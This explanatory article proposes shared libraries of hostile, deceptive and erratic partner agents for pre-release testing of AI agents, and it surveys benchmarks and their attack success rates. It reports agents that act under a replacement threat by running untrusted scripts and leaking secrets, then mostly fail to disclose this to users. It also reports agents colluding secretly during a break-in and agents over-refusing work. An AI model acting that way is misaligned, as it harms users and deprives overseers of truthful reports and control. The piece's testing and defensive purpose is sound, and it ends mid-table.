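# Shared reference libraries of adversarial partner agents for pre-release testing

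## What a shared library of adversarial partner agents is

A shared reference library of adversarial partner agents is a proposed resource for testing AI agents before release. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that searches, bargains, books and pays on someone's behalf. Increasingly, the other party to a bargain is also an agent, and the company selling one agent has no control over who wrote the other. The library would hold a curated collection of agents that are hostile, deceptive or merely erratic, and every vendor would test its product against the same collection.

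For example, a vendor may be about to release a purchasing agent for small firms. Each firm will give the agent a budget and a shopping list, and it will haggle by message with sellers' agents built by people the vendor doesn't know. Most of those agents will probably be honest, but some will be instructed to get the highest price they can, some will lie about stock, and a few will have bugs that make them act in ways no human seller would.

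Markets like this already exist on a small scale. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a classifieds market for its employees in which agents represented both parties. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part with $100 each, over one week in December 2025. The stronger models got better prices, and employees whose agents ran on weaker models did not notice. Their failure to notice should worry the vendor more than the price gap. If customers can't tell when their agent does badly, they won't complain about it after release, so the vendor has to find the problem beforehand.

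### Why friendly partners mislead

The easiest test is to let the agent bargain with a copy of itself. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, Microsoft Research, May 2026) tries this in a tiny market. One seller has ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. One buyer has $30 and values a bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off. They have five turns to agree. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, played both sides for 1,000 rounds with no special instructions. Every outcome fell in the range where both gain, so a vendor who ran only this test would release the agent.

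The team then kept GPT-5 as the buyer but instructed it to use odd strategies, which a language model had generated from some 2,500 Wikipedia articles, such as invented legal limits, made-up emergencies, and payment systems that supposedly could not go any higher. Sellers now accepted prices below their own cost in 0.5% of interactions with GPT-5 as the seller, 0.2% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 17.1% with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. A busy agent may close hundreds of deals a week, so even a 0.5% rate could mean regular losses. The sellers also held firm against the standard pressure tactics, so a vendor who had tried only obvious tricks would have passed its agent too.

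A partner that learns does far more damage. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a bargaining game over 100 units in which each side had a private cost of 30, which left 40 to share. An ordinary opponent took between 20 and 22 of the 40 from each of six models, about an even split. An automatic search then improved the opponent by repeatedly generating variants of its instructions, playing each one against the target, and keeping the most profitable to vary again. The improved opponent averaged 39.1 against GPT-5.2, nearly the whole 40, and 65 against the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Since only 40 was available, GPT-OSS-120B was agreeing to splits that lost it about 25 a game.

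These are toy markets, and the bargaining study ran 20 games per condition, so we shouldn't expect the same losses in office supplies. But in both cases, the same model got a reassuring result or a bad one on the same task depending on its partner.

### The terms, and two things a library is not

The *agent under test* is the one a vendor wants to release and whose behaviour the test measures. A *partner agent* is any other agent it deals with, whether cooperative, hostile, deceptive or erratic. A *scenario* combines one task setting with one or more specified partner agents, such as buying forty chairs from a seller that lies about delivery dates. A *reference library* is a versioned, shared collection of partner agents, together with the tasks and scoring rules that a vendor needs to test against them. Versions matter because vendors can compare scores only if their agents faced the same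 partners.

A library also needs *benign controls*, which are honest, competent partners in the same tasks. Without them, a purchasing agent that refused every offer would look safest.

Security testers already keep lists of attack prompts, texts that have made one model misbehave and can be tried on others. These lists are useful and take little effort to use, but a prompt is a single message that can't adapt to the reply. A partner agent acts over many turns. It can ask about the budget, read the answer, make a promise at turn two and exploit it at turn nine, and it can try something else if the agent under test refuses. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed attack sets can substantially understate how exploitable an agent is because they don't adapt in this way. They would replace any handcrafted collection with a new opponent trained against each target.

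That objection is fair for a library of canned attacks but weaker for a library of partners, which could include an opponent that learns and fix how much searching it may do. If each vendor trained its own opponent and decided how much to search, a good score might mean only that the vendor hadn't searched very hard.

A shared library differs from a red-team exercise, in which people attack a system for a limited time to see what breaks. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a set of agents by impersonation, social engineering, exhausting their resources and planting instructions in material that the agents would read. Because people improvise, such exercises find failures that nobody had listed beforehand. But they produce a report, and another vendor cannot have the same twenty people, in the same frame of mind, test a different agent six months later.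 A library could include partner agents based on some of the findings, which anyone could run again.

### Melting Pot, where the method comes from

The idea of testing an agent by changing the other agents around it is older than today's language-model agents. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and reward, and its fullest statement is Melting Pot, a test suite from the AI laboratory DeepMind. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) argue that a fair test needs situations the agent has never seen, and that building a new one takes about as much work as designing a computer game. They noticed that, for any one agent, the other agents are part of the situation, so replacing the other players in an existing game creates a new test with a fraction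 of the work.

Melting Pot summarises its method as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The substrate is the task environment, including the map, the objects and the rules. The background population is the set of agents that fill the remaining places, and researchers use it only for testing. The agents under test may practise in the substrate for as long as their developers like, but they first meet the background population in the test. If they do well in practice and badly in the test, the unfamiliar agents are the likely cause. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players.

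The main score is the average reward of the tested agents alone. In a game with N places, of which tested agents fill m, it is

R̄ = (1/m) · Σ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ],

where the sum runs over all N places, E[Rᵢ] is the expected total reward of the player in place i, and cᵢ is 1 if that player is under test and 0 if it belongs to the background. What the partners earn does not count, though the designers suggested tracking it separately, as a sign of harm to bystanders. To make scores comparable across games they rescaled them from 0 to 1. An agent that acts at random usually marks the bottom, and an agent trained directly on the test scenario usually marks the top.

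Scenarios also differ in who is in the majority. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be rare on the road or most of the traffic. In *resident mode*, the tested agents outnumber the background agents. One such scenario uses Clean Up, a seven-player game in which players earn reward by picking apples. The apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and cleaning it takes time away from picking. Four tested agents play with three background agents that pick apples but never clean. A group that had come to depend on particular members to do all the cleaning is likely to fail in this scenario.

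In *visitor mode* the tested agents are the minority. In Clean Up, three of them join four background agents that eat for 250 steps and then clean for 250. A tested agent that permanently stops cooperating once someone fails to cooperate will see the four eating, conclude that they are freeloaders, and retaliate against partners who were about to do their share. It would do much better to clean while they eat and eat while they clean. In Allelopathic Harvest, four tested agents join twelve others who plant green berries. The visitors get twice as much reward from red berries, but berries ripen faster the more of one colour there are, so holding out for red leaves everybody worse off.

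For the purchasing agent, visitor mode represents the first month after release, and resident mode represents the market if the product takes it over. *BazaarBench* (2026) already applies this design to agent commerce. It simulates 30 days in a second-hand marketplace of 100 agents that all run on one model, then switches 20 of them to the model under test and leaves the other 80 unchanged.

Melting Pot also gave an early demonstration that scores with cooperative training partners can mislead. In two of its games, agents trained on the group's combined reward and agents trained on their own reward scored about equally well among themselves. Against the background population, the group-reward agents scored closer to random play than the others did. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so anyone who didn't cooperate could exploit them. Training on individual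 reward isn't always better, though, since in Clean Up only the group-reward agents learned to do significantly better than chance.

### What became of the suite

The 2021 paper ended with the expectation that the suite would improve over time as its maintainers added the latest agents to the background populations, because better learning methods make better test partners.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the Melting Pot suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. The new version replaced all the original partners, according to the release log in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest in 2023 that drew more than 600 participants. Teams could study 22 public scenarios, while the organisers kept the code of another 51 private for the final ranking. Of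 the 23 teams in that ranking, 8 beat the best existing baseline. The contest's scenarios and partners joined the public release in June 2024.

But those partners were the organisers' own, either taken from the earlier suite or made by the same method. The 2021 expectation would have suggested adding the contestants' agents to the background populations, but the log has no entry for this. It records two mistakes in the contest material, a scenario with the wrong partner and another that duplicated the scenario next to it. Version 2.4.0, the last release listed, fixes both and adds no new partners. On its *Melting Pot* page, Google DeepMind says it plans to maintain and extend the suite "in the coming years", and also that the suite is not an officially supported Google product.

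Researchers still use Melting Pot. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) tests a method for game characters on version 2.4.0. Testing agents with unfamiliar partners has also spread well beyond the suite. *PopGen* (2026), for instance, uses scripted partners that its agents never met in training. But a public suite that doesn't change becomes familiar. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) asked twelve language models to describe Clean Up. The eight open-weight models answered that they didn't know it, while all four models available only through their makers' servers described the original game. Melting Pot's rules allow agents to know the game in any detail, but it would be a problem if later models could also describe the partners.

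Melting Pot as it stands also cannot test the purchasing agent. Its players see pixels and move around a map, and its designers named language as the largest area they had left out. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 Concordia contest later applied the protocol to agents that talk.

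### The case for sharing

A vendor could build all of this privately, and a large one may well do so. But if two vendors both claim to have tested their purchasing agents against hostile sellers, a customer can't use those claims to compare the agents without common partners, because the sellers may have been different or more hostile in one test than in the other. *Position: Agent Evaluation Should Be Agentified*, which introduces the testing platform AgentBeats, describes the same problem in agent evaluation generally.

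A shared library would also save vendors the cost of developing their own adversarial partners. Huang and colleagues generated about 30,000 candidate strategies and ran thousands of negotiations to see which ones worked. It makes little sense for forty vendors to each repeat that work, and the smallest won't do it at all. With a library, a five-person company could test against partners it could never have built. Somebody would still have to pay for the model calls in every run. The Melting Pot contest set aside up to $50,000 in computing for underrepresented groups and groups that lacked the means, and a library would probably need something similar to be accessible to small vendors.

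The proposal raises two doubts. One is *staleness*, where a library gradually stops revealing failures as attacks and agents change. The other is *overfitting*, where a vendor may get better at handling the library's partners without improving as much at handling new ones.

### How far the proposal has got

Searches up to October 2026 found benchmarks, competitions and platforms that supply parts of the idea, but no maintained library of partner agents shared by several vendors. The searches would not have found a private arrangement among a few companies.

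Good components for a shared library already exist, and most of them are new. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests each bargaining agent in 1,800 negotiations against simulated counterparts from six behavioural families. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) includes a simulator with nine kinds of market, including a deceptive one where either side may misrepresent the goods. The counterparty in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) follows fixed rules and uses deception and planted instructions. It needs no language model to run or to score, so repeating it exactly takes little compute. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) provides open infrastructure for testing a complete agent, including its tools and policies, over 25 adversarial turns per run.

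The closest thing to a library release that the search found is *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026). It has a version number, an open licence, a set of scenarios, ready-made attackers and checksums that let users verify they have the same files. The release leaves out the harnesses that competition participants wrote. A harness is the code around a model that builds its prompts, keeps its memory, connects its tools and reads its outputs. A vendor can therefore download the baseline attackers but not the ones that outside participants built.

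## Choosing which partners the library should contain

A purchasing agent can lose money to an attacker or to an honest seller whose software has a bug, so the library's curators have to decide what kinds of partner to include before they decide how many. They also have to describe each partner precisely enough that two vendors who test against it are running the same test.

### Hostile, deceptive and erratic partners

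The simplest way to sort partners is by what drives them. A *hostile* partner gains from the other side's loss. A *deceptive* partner hides its aims or states falsehoods. An *erratic* partner has no stable aim, is broken, or is incompetent.

It's better to count a buyer's loss from the point at which the buyer should have walked away. Every seller would like a higher price, so if every extra dollar counted as a loss, nearly all sellers would count as hostile. Suppose a chair is worth $150 to a small firm. A seller that pushes the price from $130 to $145 is a tough bargainer, but one that tries to get $180 is hostile.

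The kinds of partner overlap. A seller can be hostile without being deceptive, for example by openly threatening to stop the firm's paper deliveries unless the firm overpays for chairs. It can also deceive without hostility, as when it invents a rival bidder to speed up a deal that suits both sides. A seller that takes a deposit for chairs it doesn't have is both hostile and deceptive. In Huang and colleagues' coffee market, some odd strategies, such as inventing legal limits, made a buyer look broken when it was trying to get the seller's money.

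Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a mixture of partners that no one had selected. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes bots there that produced both nonsense philosophy and manipulative scams, often with people secretly steering them. Another agent could hardly have told from a single message whether the sender was malfunctioning, running a scam or controlled by a person.

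Hostile, deceptive and erratic sellers call for different responses. If a hostile seller is telling the truth, the agent under test should hold its price and be ready to leave. Checking the facts won't help, because nobody disputes them. If the seller is deceptive, the agent should check the seller's claims against something the seller doesn't control, such as the marketplace's stock record. An erratic seller may still be worth buying from, but the agent should restate the whole order, get a clear confirmation and pay only once.

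Confusing erratic sellers with fraudulent ones causes harm. An agent that reports an erratic seller as a fraud punishes an honest business for a software fault. If the agent instead treats a fraudulent seller as merely confused and asks it to confirm the delivery date, the seller will repeat the lie.

The agent under test doesn't know which kind of partner it has met, and a false stock figure looks the same whether it comes from a liar or an out-of-date database. But the curators wrote the partner, so they know its kind and can decide beforehand what a good response would be. If a partner belongs to two kinds, they should give it both labels.

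### What a partner specification contains

A partner specification defines in writing what a partner wants, what it may do and when it has succeeded. Suppose the purchasing agent has to buy 40 office chairs at no more than $150 each, for delivery by 30 June. The table gives illustrative specifications for two sellers the agent might meet, one that bargains in bad faith and one that is erratic.

| Field | Seller that bargains in bad faith | Erratic seller |
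|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get paid for 40 chairs, whether or not it can deliver them | None that lasts; it reacts to the latest message |
| Private knowledge | It has 12 chairs, and the next shipment arrives in September | It has 60 chairs at $140 each |
| Permitted actions | Send messages, quotes and invoices; lie about stock, dates and other buyers; send no files or links | Send messages, quotes and invoices; repeat old quotes, send an invoice twice, change 40 chairs to 400 |
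| Turn and cost budget | 12 messages and $0.50 of model use per run | 20 messages; a simple script, so no model cost |
| Persistence | Remembers the whole conversation; returns twice with a new offer after a refusal; remembers nothing between runs | Forgets anything older than four messages; never ends the conversation |
| Identity claimed | A large wholesaler (false) | A local furniture shop (true) |
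| Event that counts as failure | The payment log shows money sent to this seller for more than 12 chairs | The log shows two payments for one order, or payment for any number other than 40, or the agent is still talking at message 20 without having bought, left or asked its user |

The last row takes the most thought. It needs to name an event that can be checked in the log, such as a payment, because two vendors could disagree about whether an agent was "fooled". The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the partner brings about the failure defined in advance, so it means little until someone has written this row.

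The agent must also be able to avoid the failure. The marketplace in this scenario would need a stock record that the agent can open, showing that the wholesaler has 12 chairs. Without one, even a careful agent could only guess, and the test would mostly measure the agent's general level of suspicion.

Limits on what a partner may do make failures easier to diagnose. If the wholesaler could also send malicious files, a bad result wouldn't show whether the agent believed a lie about stock or opened something it shouldn't have. Another partner can send the files. The budget matters for comparison because a seller with 12 attempts at persuasion is a different test from one with 200, even when the goal is the same.

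### Service providers that ask for too much

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is a benchmark that shows what a large set of specified partners looks like and what it can find. It has 12 user personas, four each for travel, real estate and insurance. Each persona has a task, such as buying a first home, and a simulated store of emails, calendar entries, financial documents and medical history. An assistant works for the user and deals with an external agent that holds a catalogue of 158 to 184 options, including insurance plans with prices and ratings.

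The external agent provides these services, but it also tries to carry out one of 864 attacks over several turns. It can't alter the assistant's model or instructions, so it can only attack through conversation.

Of the 864 attacks, 611 target private information, which Gomaa and colleagues sorted by how closely it relates to the task. About a third of these privacy attacks target something unrelated, such as details of an employer while the user is planning a holiday. Another 29% target something related that the provider doesn't need, such as the dates of past trips. The remaining 36% target information that the provider does need in some form. For example, an estate agent needs to know that a buyer wants room for visiting family, but not that the visitors are parents who come every month from Vancouver. For these attacks, the benchmark records both the raw fact and an acceptable general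 version, so an assistant can pass without refusing to answer.

The other 253 are security attacks, which try to cause an action the user didn't want. About 61% push the assistant toward more expensive or unsuitable options, a quarter try to cancel something the user already has, and the rest misuse the user's email.

Each attack comes with a record much like a partner specification. For a privacy attack, the record lists the target item, the exact text in the user's files that would count as a leak, the request to make, and a plausible reason for making it. GPT-5 served as the judge, checking for the listed text in the assistant's messages to the outside agent, the unwanted item in the final plan, or the forbidden action in the tool log. GPT-5 was also one of the seven models tested, but it did worst, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself.

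All seven models were tested on the travel attacks. The last column gives the share of required plan components that each assistant completed during the security attacks.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 95% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 94% |
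| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 79% |

Gomaa and colleagues also report averages over all three domains for four of the models. Privacy attacks succeeded 85% of the time against GPT-5, 73% against Claude Sonnet 4, 60% against o3-mini and 38% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security attacks succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-5, 37% against o3-mini, 24% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% against Claude Sonnet 4.

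These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about products on sale today. The models' ranking is more interesting, because it differed between privacy and security attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 gave away private information more often than two of the other three models, yet it was the hardest of the four to talk into a harmful action. A vendor using a library of only security attacks would have concluded that this model was the safe choice. A single score for "resistance to hostile partners" would also have hidden the difference.

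The attacks look ordinary in the transcripts. In one, a user asked the assistant to evaluate her sports insurance and suggest improvements. The external agent recommended a premium plan, then proposed cancelling the existing sports cover to avoid paying twice. The assistant cancelled it, along with a second policy add-on, without checking whether the new plan covered rock climbing. In another, a user wanted to schedule a house purchase without affecting his work, and the assistant cancelled his performance review.

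In the seven conversations that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the harmful request usually came at turn two or three, after the outside agent had already given useful help. This is a good reason to include partners that can provide such help. A demand for the company's bank password is much easier to refuse when a seller opens with it than when the seller has just found the right chairs at a good price.

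Not all of the successes are equally serious, though. One privacy leak consisted of telling a provider that the user was going climbing in the Peak District with friends. Cancelling someone's insurance is much worse. A library that counts all successes equally will give a lot of weight to the failures that are easiest to produce.

### Pressure from a crowd

All of those attacks come from a single external agent. In 2026 the technology company AE Studio tested what happens when many agents push in the same direction. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token, which works like a password. They could enter a forum that contained the solution and 24 other agents. To get the solution, the coding agents had to hand over the token and run a setup script from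 an untrusted source.

Across 181 trials with the crowd, agents gave away the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%. In the control condition, an ordinary forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. AE Studio had explicitly told the agents that the token was secret. In some trials it also told them that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Under that threat, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without it.

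The threat came from the agent's own instructions, not from the crowd. The same partners can therefore look more or less dangerous depending on the task, so curators need to vary the task as well. How the agent finds its partners also matters. HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, an aggregator's account, describes 49 further runs in which the instructions didn't mention the forum. The agents opened it in 80% of those runs and signed up in 59%, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

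GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, both cheaper, accounted for much of the leaking. TechRadar presents this as a pattern in which cheaper models leak more, but Gomaa and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with more capable models leaking more.

The two results are compatible. AE Studio's agents had a rule about one named secret, and a better model may be better at following a rule. The travel and insurance assistants had no rule for each fact, so they had to judge what a provider needed to know, and an assistant that works hard to personalise a plan has more reason to share. There are other possible explanations, since the models come from different years and the tasks have little in common. But a vendor that tested only with explicit secrets could easily miss an assistant that shares too much when no rule covers a fact, so the library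 should include partners that test for each weakness.

### Looking for gaps

A grid is a simple way to see what a collection lacks. Curators list the kinds of partner along one axis, the tasks along another and the stakes along a third, then place every partner in a cell. The slice for one task, buying chairs, might look like this.

| Stake | Hostile | Deceptive | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Demands a large surcharge just before delivery | Claims stock that it doesn't have | Sends the same invoice twice |
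| Private information | Refuses to quote until it learns the budget | Asks for bank statements as a "standard credit check" | Pastes other customers' details into its replies and asks the buyer to correct them |
| Existing commitments | Threatens to stop an unrelated supply contract | Recommends cancelling a warranty as redundant | Confirms, cancels and reconfirms the same order |

The 864 attacks in ConVerse cover only part of a grid like this. All of them come from a service provider with a plausible story, and 71% concern private information. That focus fits the benchmark's purpose, but a library that adopted all 864 would still have nothing in the column for partners that are merely broken.

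The evidence is against using one task to stand in for another, even though doing so would make the grid much smaller. When the external agent tried to get healthcare data from Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded in 96% of attempts in insurance, where questions about health sound normal, and 50% in real estate. The real-estate figure is uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way, but even its upper end is below the insurance figure.

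Three kinds of partner, ten tasks and four levels of stakes make 120 combinations, and no curator will cover them all equally well. It seems sensible to start with those where a mistake would be damaging and hard to undo, such as payments that can't be reversed, and to publish a list of the empty ones so that vendors know what the library doesn't cover.

A cell can also contain twenty partners that are really one partner in different words. *PopGen* offers a rough check. It converts each partner's written description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, and scales every embedding to length one. For K partners with embeddings e₁ to e_K, diversity is the average distance between pairs:

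D = [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ √(2(1 − eₖ·eₗ)),

where the sum runs over every pair and eₖ·eₗ is the dot product, which is 1 for identical embeddings. Two identical descriptions therefore have a distance of 0. A low average suggests that the curators have been repeating themselves. But a high one is no guarantee of quality, because nonsense descriptions are also very different from one another. *PopGen* therefore generates more descriptions than it needs and has a language model select the best. Quality here means that a real player might act this way, that the behaviour fits the task, and that the description is specific.

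To find kinds of partner that nobody thought to describe, the curators need partners from someone who hasn't been working from the same list of descriptions. *PopGen* used a small set of hand-designed partners in its evaluation. Its researchers specified these partners' behaviours in advance, without language models, and never showed them to the models generating the training partners. If an agent does well against the library but badly against partners like these, the library probably has a gap.

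Random and incompetent partners belong in that outside set too. The case for them goes back to *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a training method called Fictitious Co-Play. In a cooking game where two players deliver as many soups as they can, the method trains an agent with 32 partners, each saved at untrained, average and expert stages. Strouse and colleagues then tested the agent with three sets of unfamiliar partners: a model that imitated human players, a varied set of skilled agents, and agents with random starting settings that had learned nothing.

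The pair delivered an average of 11.2 soups per game when the stranger was skilled and 8.6 when the stranger was untrained. For a version of the agent that had practised only with experts, the averages were 6.9 with skilled strangers and 1.0 with untrained ones. A developer who tested that version only with skilled strangers would have seen a mediocre agent and missed that it was close to useless with untrained ones.

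Fictitious Co-Play also illustrates why one outside set of partners isn't enough. *PopGen* used the method as a baseline in a version of the same cooking game, where it scored zero in all five training runs with the hand-designed partner that suited it worst. This doesn't overturn the 2021 result, because the set-ups differ and a worst case is a harsher measure than an average. But a method that had coped with one team's unfamiliar partners failed completely with at least one of another team's. Both studies used cooperative games with no hostile partners. The gaps could be larger in a market, where some partners will be looking for them.

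### The limits of the curators' imagination

Any list of adversarial partners, however well organised, is largely limited to attacks its curators could imagine, and attackers have no reason to keep to those. Using a language model to write the list doesn't remove this limit. Gomaa and colleagues generated their attacks with Claude Sonnet 4 and checked them by hand. On the travel tasks, security attacks succeeded least often against the two Claude models. That may be a coincidence, but a model may also be better at spotting the kind of attack it would generate itself. Gomaa and colleagues acknowledge that automated search, reinforcement learning or human attackers could reveal other kinds of weakness.

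Basing partners on real incidents is one remedy. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a difficult cybersecurity task broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, but about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When the agent that created the board was running out of its computing budget, it passed its work to a successor, which began assigning jobs to the others.

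A curator thinking about dishonest sellers would be unlikely to come up with this partner. It is another agent much like the agent under test, and it offers help, company and a role in a project that nobody authorised. It doesn't fit well under any of the three kinds, since its goal needn't be to make the agent under test lose anything, and the people harmed may be third parties. AE Studio took its idea for the forum test from this incident, so turning an incident into a set of specified partners can be quite direct.

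Incidents also reveal failures that need no attacker. At Northeastern University, a researcher asked an AI agent to arrange a meeting with a colleague. The agent refused, but volunteered the colleague's email address so that he could arrange it himself. The same research group used sustained emotional pressure to guilt agents into exceeding their permissions. Curators could base a partner on each episode, and the one based on the meeting request would be entirely friendly.

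Incident reports cover only the failures that somebody notices. Of the 43 agents that gave away the token to join AE Studio's forum, only 8 told their users without prompting, although all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 told their users without prompting and 109 admitted it when asked. (These counts are too large for the 181 main trials alone, so they apparently include other runs.) If deployed agents behave similarly, their owners will hear about only a minority of these failures, and a library built from incident reports will contain too few quiet leaks relative to dramatic break-ins.

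Automated search, which Wang and colleagues used to improve their bargaining opponent, can find tactics that no curator would have written down, especially if it produces an adaptive partner, which changes its approach in response to the agent under test. But only the score guides the search, so someone has to think of a stake before the search can explore it. For example, a search for the most profitable seller is unlikely to produce one that loses track of its own orders, or one that steals medical records if those records earn nothing in the game.

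Search is good for filling a cell, incidents are better for finding a missing row or column, and the curators' own list is mainly a starting point. It would help to add each partner's origin to its specification, because users should know if 90% of a library comes from the same four people and one language model.

### Why every hostile partner needs an honest counterpart

Suppose a library consists of 50 hostile sellers. A vendor submits a purchasing agent that answers every message with a polite refusal. No seller gets paid, so the attack success rate is zero and the agent ranks first. A second agent buys well but falls for 3 of the 50 sellers, so it scores 6% and looks worse.

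If the library also includes a benign control for each hostile seller, offering the same goods, the first agent completes none of the 50 honest purchases and the second completes 46. A firm that needs chairs would do better with the second agent, though it might reasonably still find 6% too high.

Agents close to the polite refuser can appear in practice. HeadTopics reports that in AE Studio's test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part at all, and that the providers' content filters cut short its trials and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that never starts work can't leak a token, so a scoreboard that counted only leaks would rank it level with GPT-6.1-Sol, which took part and refused the crowd's requests.

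In the travel results, security attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 3.5 in only 2% of cases and against Claude Sonnet 4 in 4%, a difference well within the margin of error. But Haiku completed 64% of the required plan and Sonnet completed 94%. Haiku may have been too suspicious to finish the job, or it may just have been a weaker planner. We can't tell which, because Gomaa and colleagues measured usefulness during the attacks and report no runs with an honest travel agent. If Haiku had planned just as poorly in such runs, suspicion of the attacker would be an unlikely explanation. If it had planned much better, the attacks would have been making its plans less complete even when they failed.

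AE Studio's ordinary forum is a different kind of control, which shows how often agents give away the token without the crowd. They did so in 2% of those runs, so the crowd accounts for roughly 13 of the 15 percentage points. A vendor needs both this baseline and a measure of completed work, and can get them from one honest partner by recording leaks and results in the same run.

A control works best when it differs as little as possible from the hostile partner. If all the dishonest sellers ask for financial details and none of the honest ones ask for anything, an agent can pass by refusing to answer any question. The honest wholesaler should therefore need some information too, such as a delivery address and a tax number for the invoice. An honest estate agent should ask about guest rooms, and the assistant should say that the buyer needs one without mentioning the monthly visits from Vancouver.

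Some honest sellers should also look a little suspicious. A new shop has no reviews. Its owner may have set up its agent badly, so that the agent answers slowly and in odd English, and the shop may really have only 40 chairs left. A purchasing agent that turns this shop away hasn't protected its user from any harm, and if thousands of purchasing agents do the same, new shops will find it very hard to sell anything.

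## Building the partners from scripts, recordings, prompted models and training

A developer has to turn each partner specification into a program that answers messages. For the wholesaler that sells 40 chairs but has only 12, she has four options. She can write its behaviour as fixed rules, or give a language model the wholesaler's goal and let it write the messages. If a similar seller has already cheated an agent, she can replay its messages. Or she can train a model until it is good at cheating purchasing agents. The options differ in cost, and in whether two vendors who test against "the wholesaler" are testing against the same seller.

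### Fixed scripts

To write a script, the developer lists the situations a conversation can reach, such as a request for a quote or an order awaiting payment, and decides what the partner does in each. She then writes the messages, or templates for them. If some moves depend on chance, she fixes the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws, so that they are the same in every run. ThoughtJack, a software package for security testing, runs scripted hostile servers and clients over three protocols that agents use to reach tools, other agents and user interfaces.

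A script can be quite sophisticated. In *TERMS-Bench*, the simulated seller starts each negotiation with a hidden minimum price, a degree of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed formulas turn these, along with the buyer's behaviour, into moves. If the seller last asked for p and its minimum is r, its next price is

p′ = p − λ(p − r) + ε,

where λ is the share of the remaining distance that it gives up and ε is a small random amount. Urgency raises λ and an aggressive stance lowers it. Another rule stops the price from going up or falling below r. A seller that last asked $180 for a chair, would accept $120 and has a λ of 0.25 will ask for about $165 next.

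GPT-5.2 then puts the move into words but can't change the price. This makes a bad result much easier to interpret. When two language models bargain, a high price may mean a weak buyer or an unusually stubborn seller. Here the evaluators know the seller's rules, so they can estimate what an ideal buyer would have got from it. Twelve of the thirteen models tested closed more than 90% of the deals in which some price suited both sides, but they differed more in their share of the available gain, which ranged from 52% to 69%.

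Scripts take some days to write, need almost no resources to run, and repeat their rules exactly, but they are less realistic. When *TERMS-Bench* replaced its invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products, the ranking of eleven models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.90). This suggests that the invented prices had little effect on the ranking. The seller's rules stayed the same, however, so the result doesn't show whether real sellers behave like the scripted one.

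Scripts most often fail on questions their authors didn't foresee. If the purchasing agent asks the wholesaler for a photograph of the chairs in its warehouse, a script without an answer will probably repeat its quote. If the agent then walks away, it has noticed a clumsy program rather than a fraud.

### Language models with a goal

A language model can answer the question about the photograph. The developer puts the specification into the model's instructions, gives the model any catalogue or files a real seller would have, and connects it to the agent under test. She also writes code that ends the run when the budget is spent and checks the log for the failure event.

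The service providers that Gomaa and colleagues built work in this way. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, adds that the benchmark prompts a provider to give up an attack after a few turns if the assistant resists it. This is a reasonable way to save money, but a real fraudster with more time might not stop, so the attack success rates may be too low for that kind of opponent.

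*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li at the computing company Lambda, measures how much persistence helps an attacker. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model does an office task, such as drafting replies to support tickets, reviewing code or assessing vendors. An attacking model controls one piece of text that the defender reads, such as a vendor's email. Software checks the defender's output for a failure defined in advance, like a leaked password or an approval that the evidence doesn't support. If there is no failure, the attacker receives the defender's reply and the scorer's feedback, then tries again, up to 15 times. The defender has no record of earlier attempts.

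Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each of the nine pairings played five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. The table shows the share of battles each defender loses if scoring stops after a given round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
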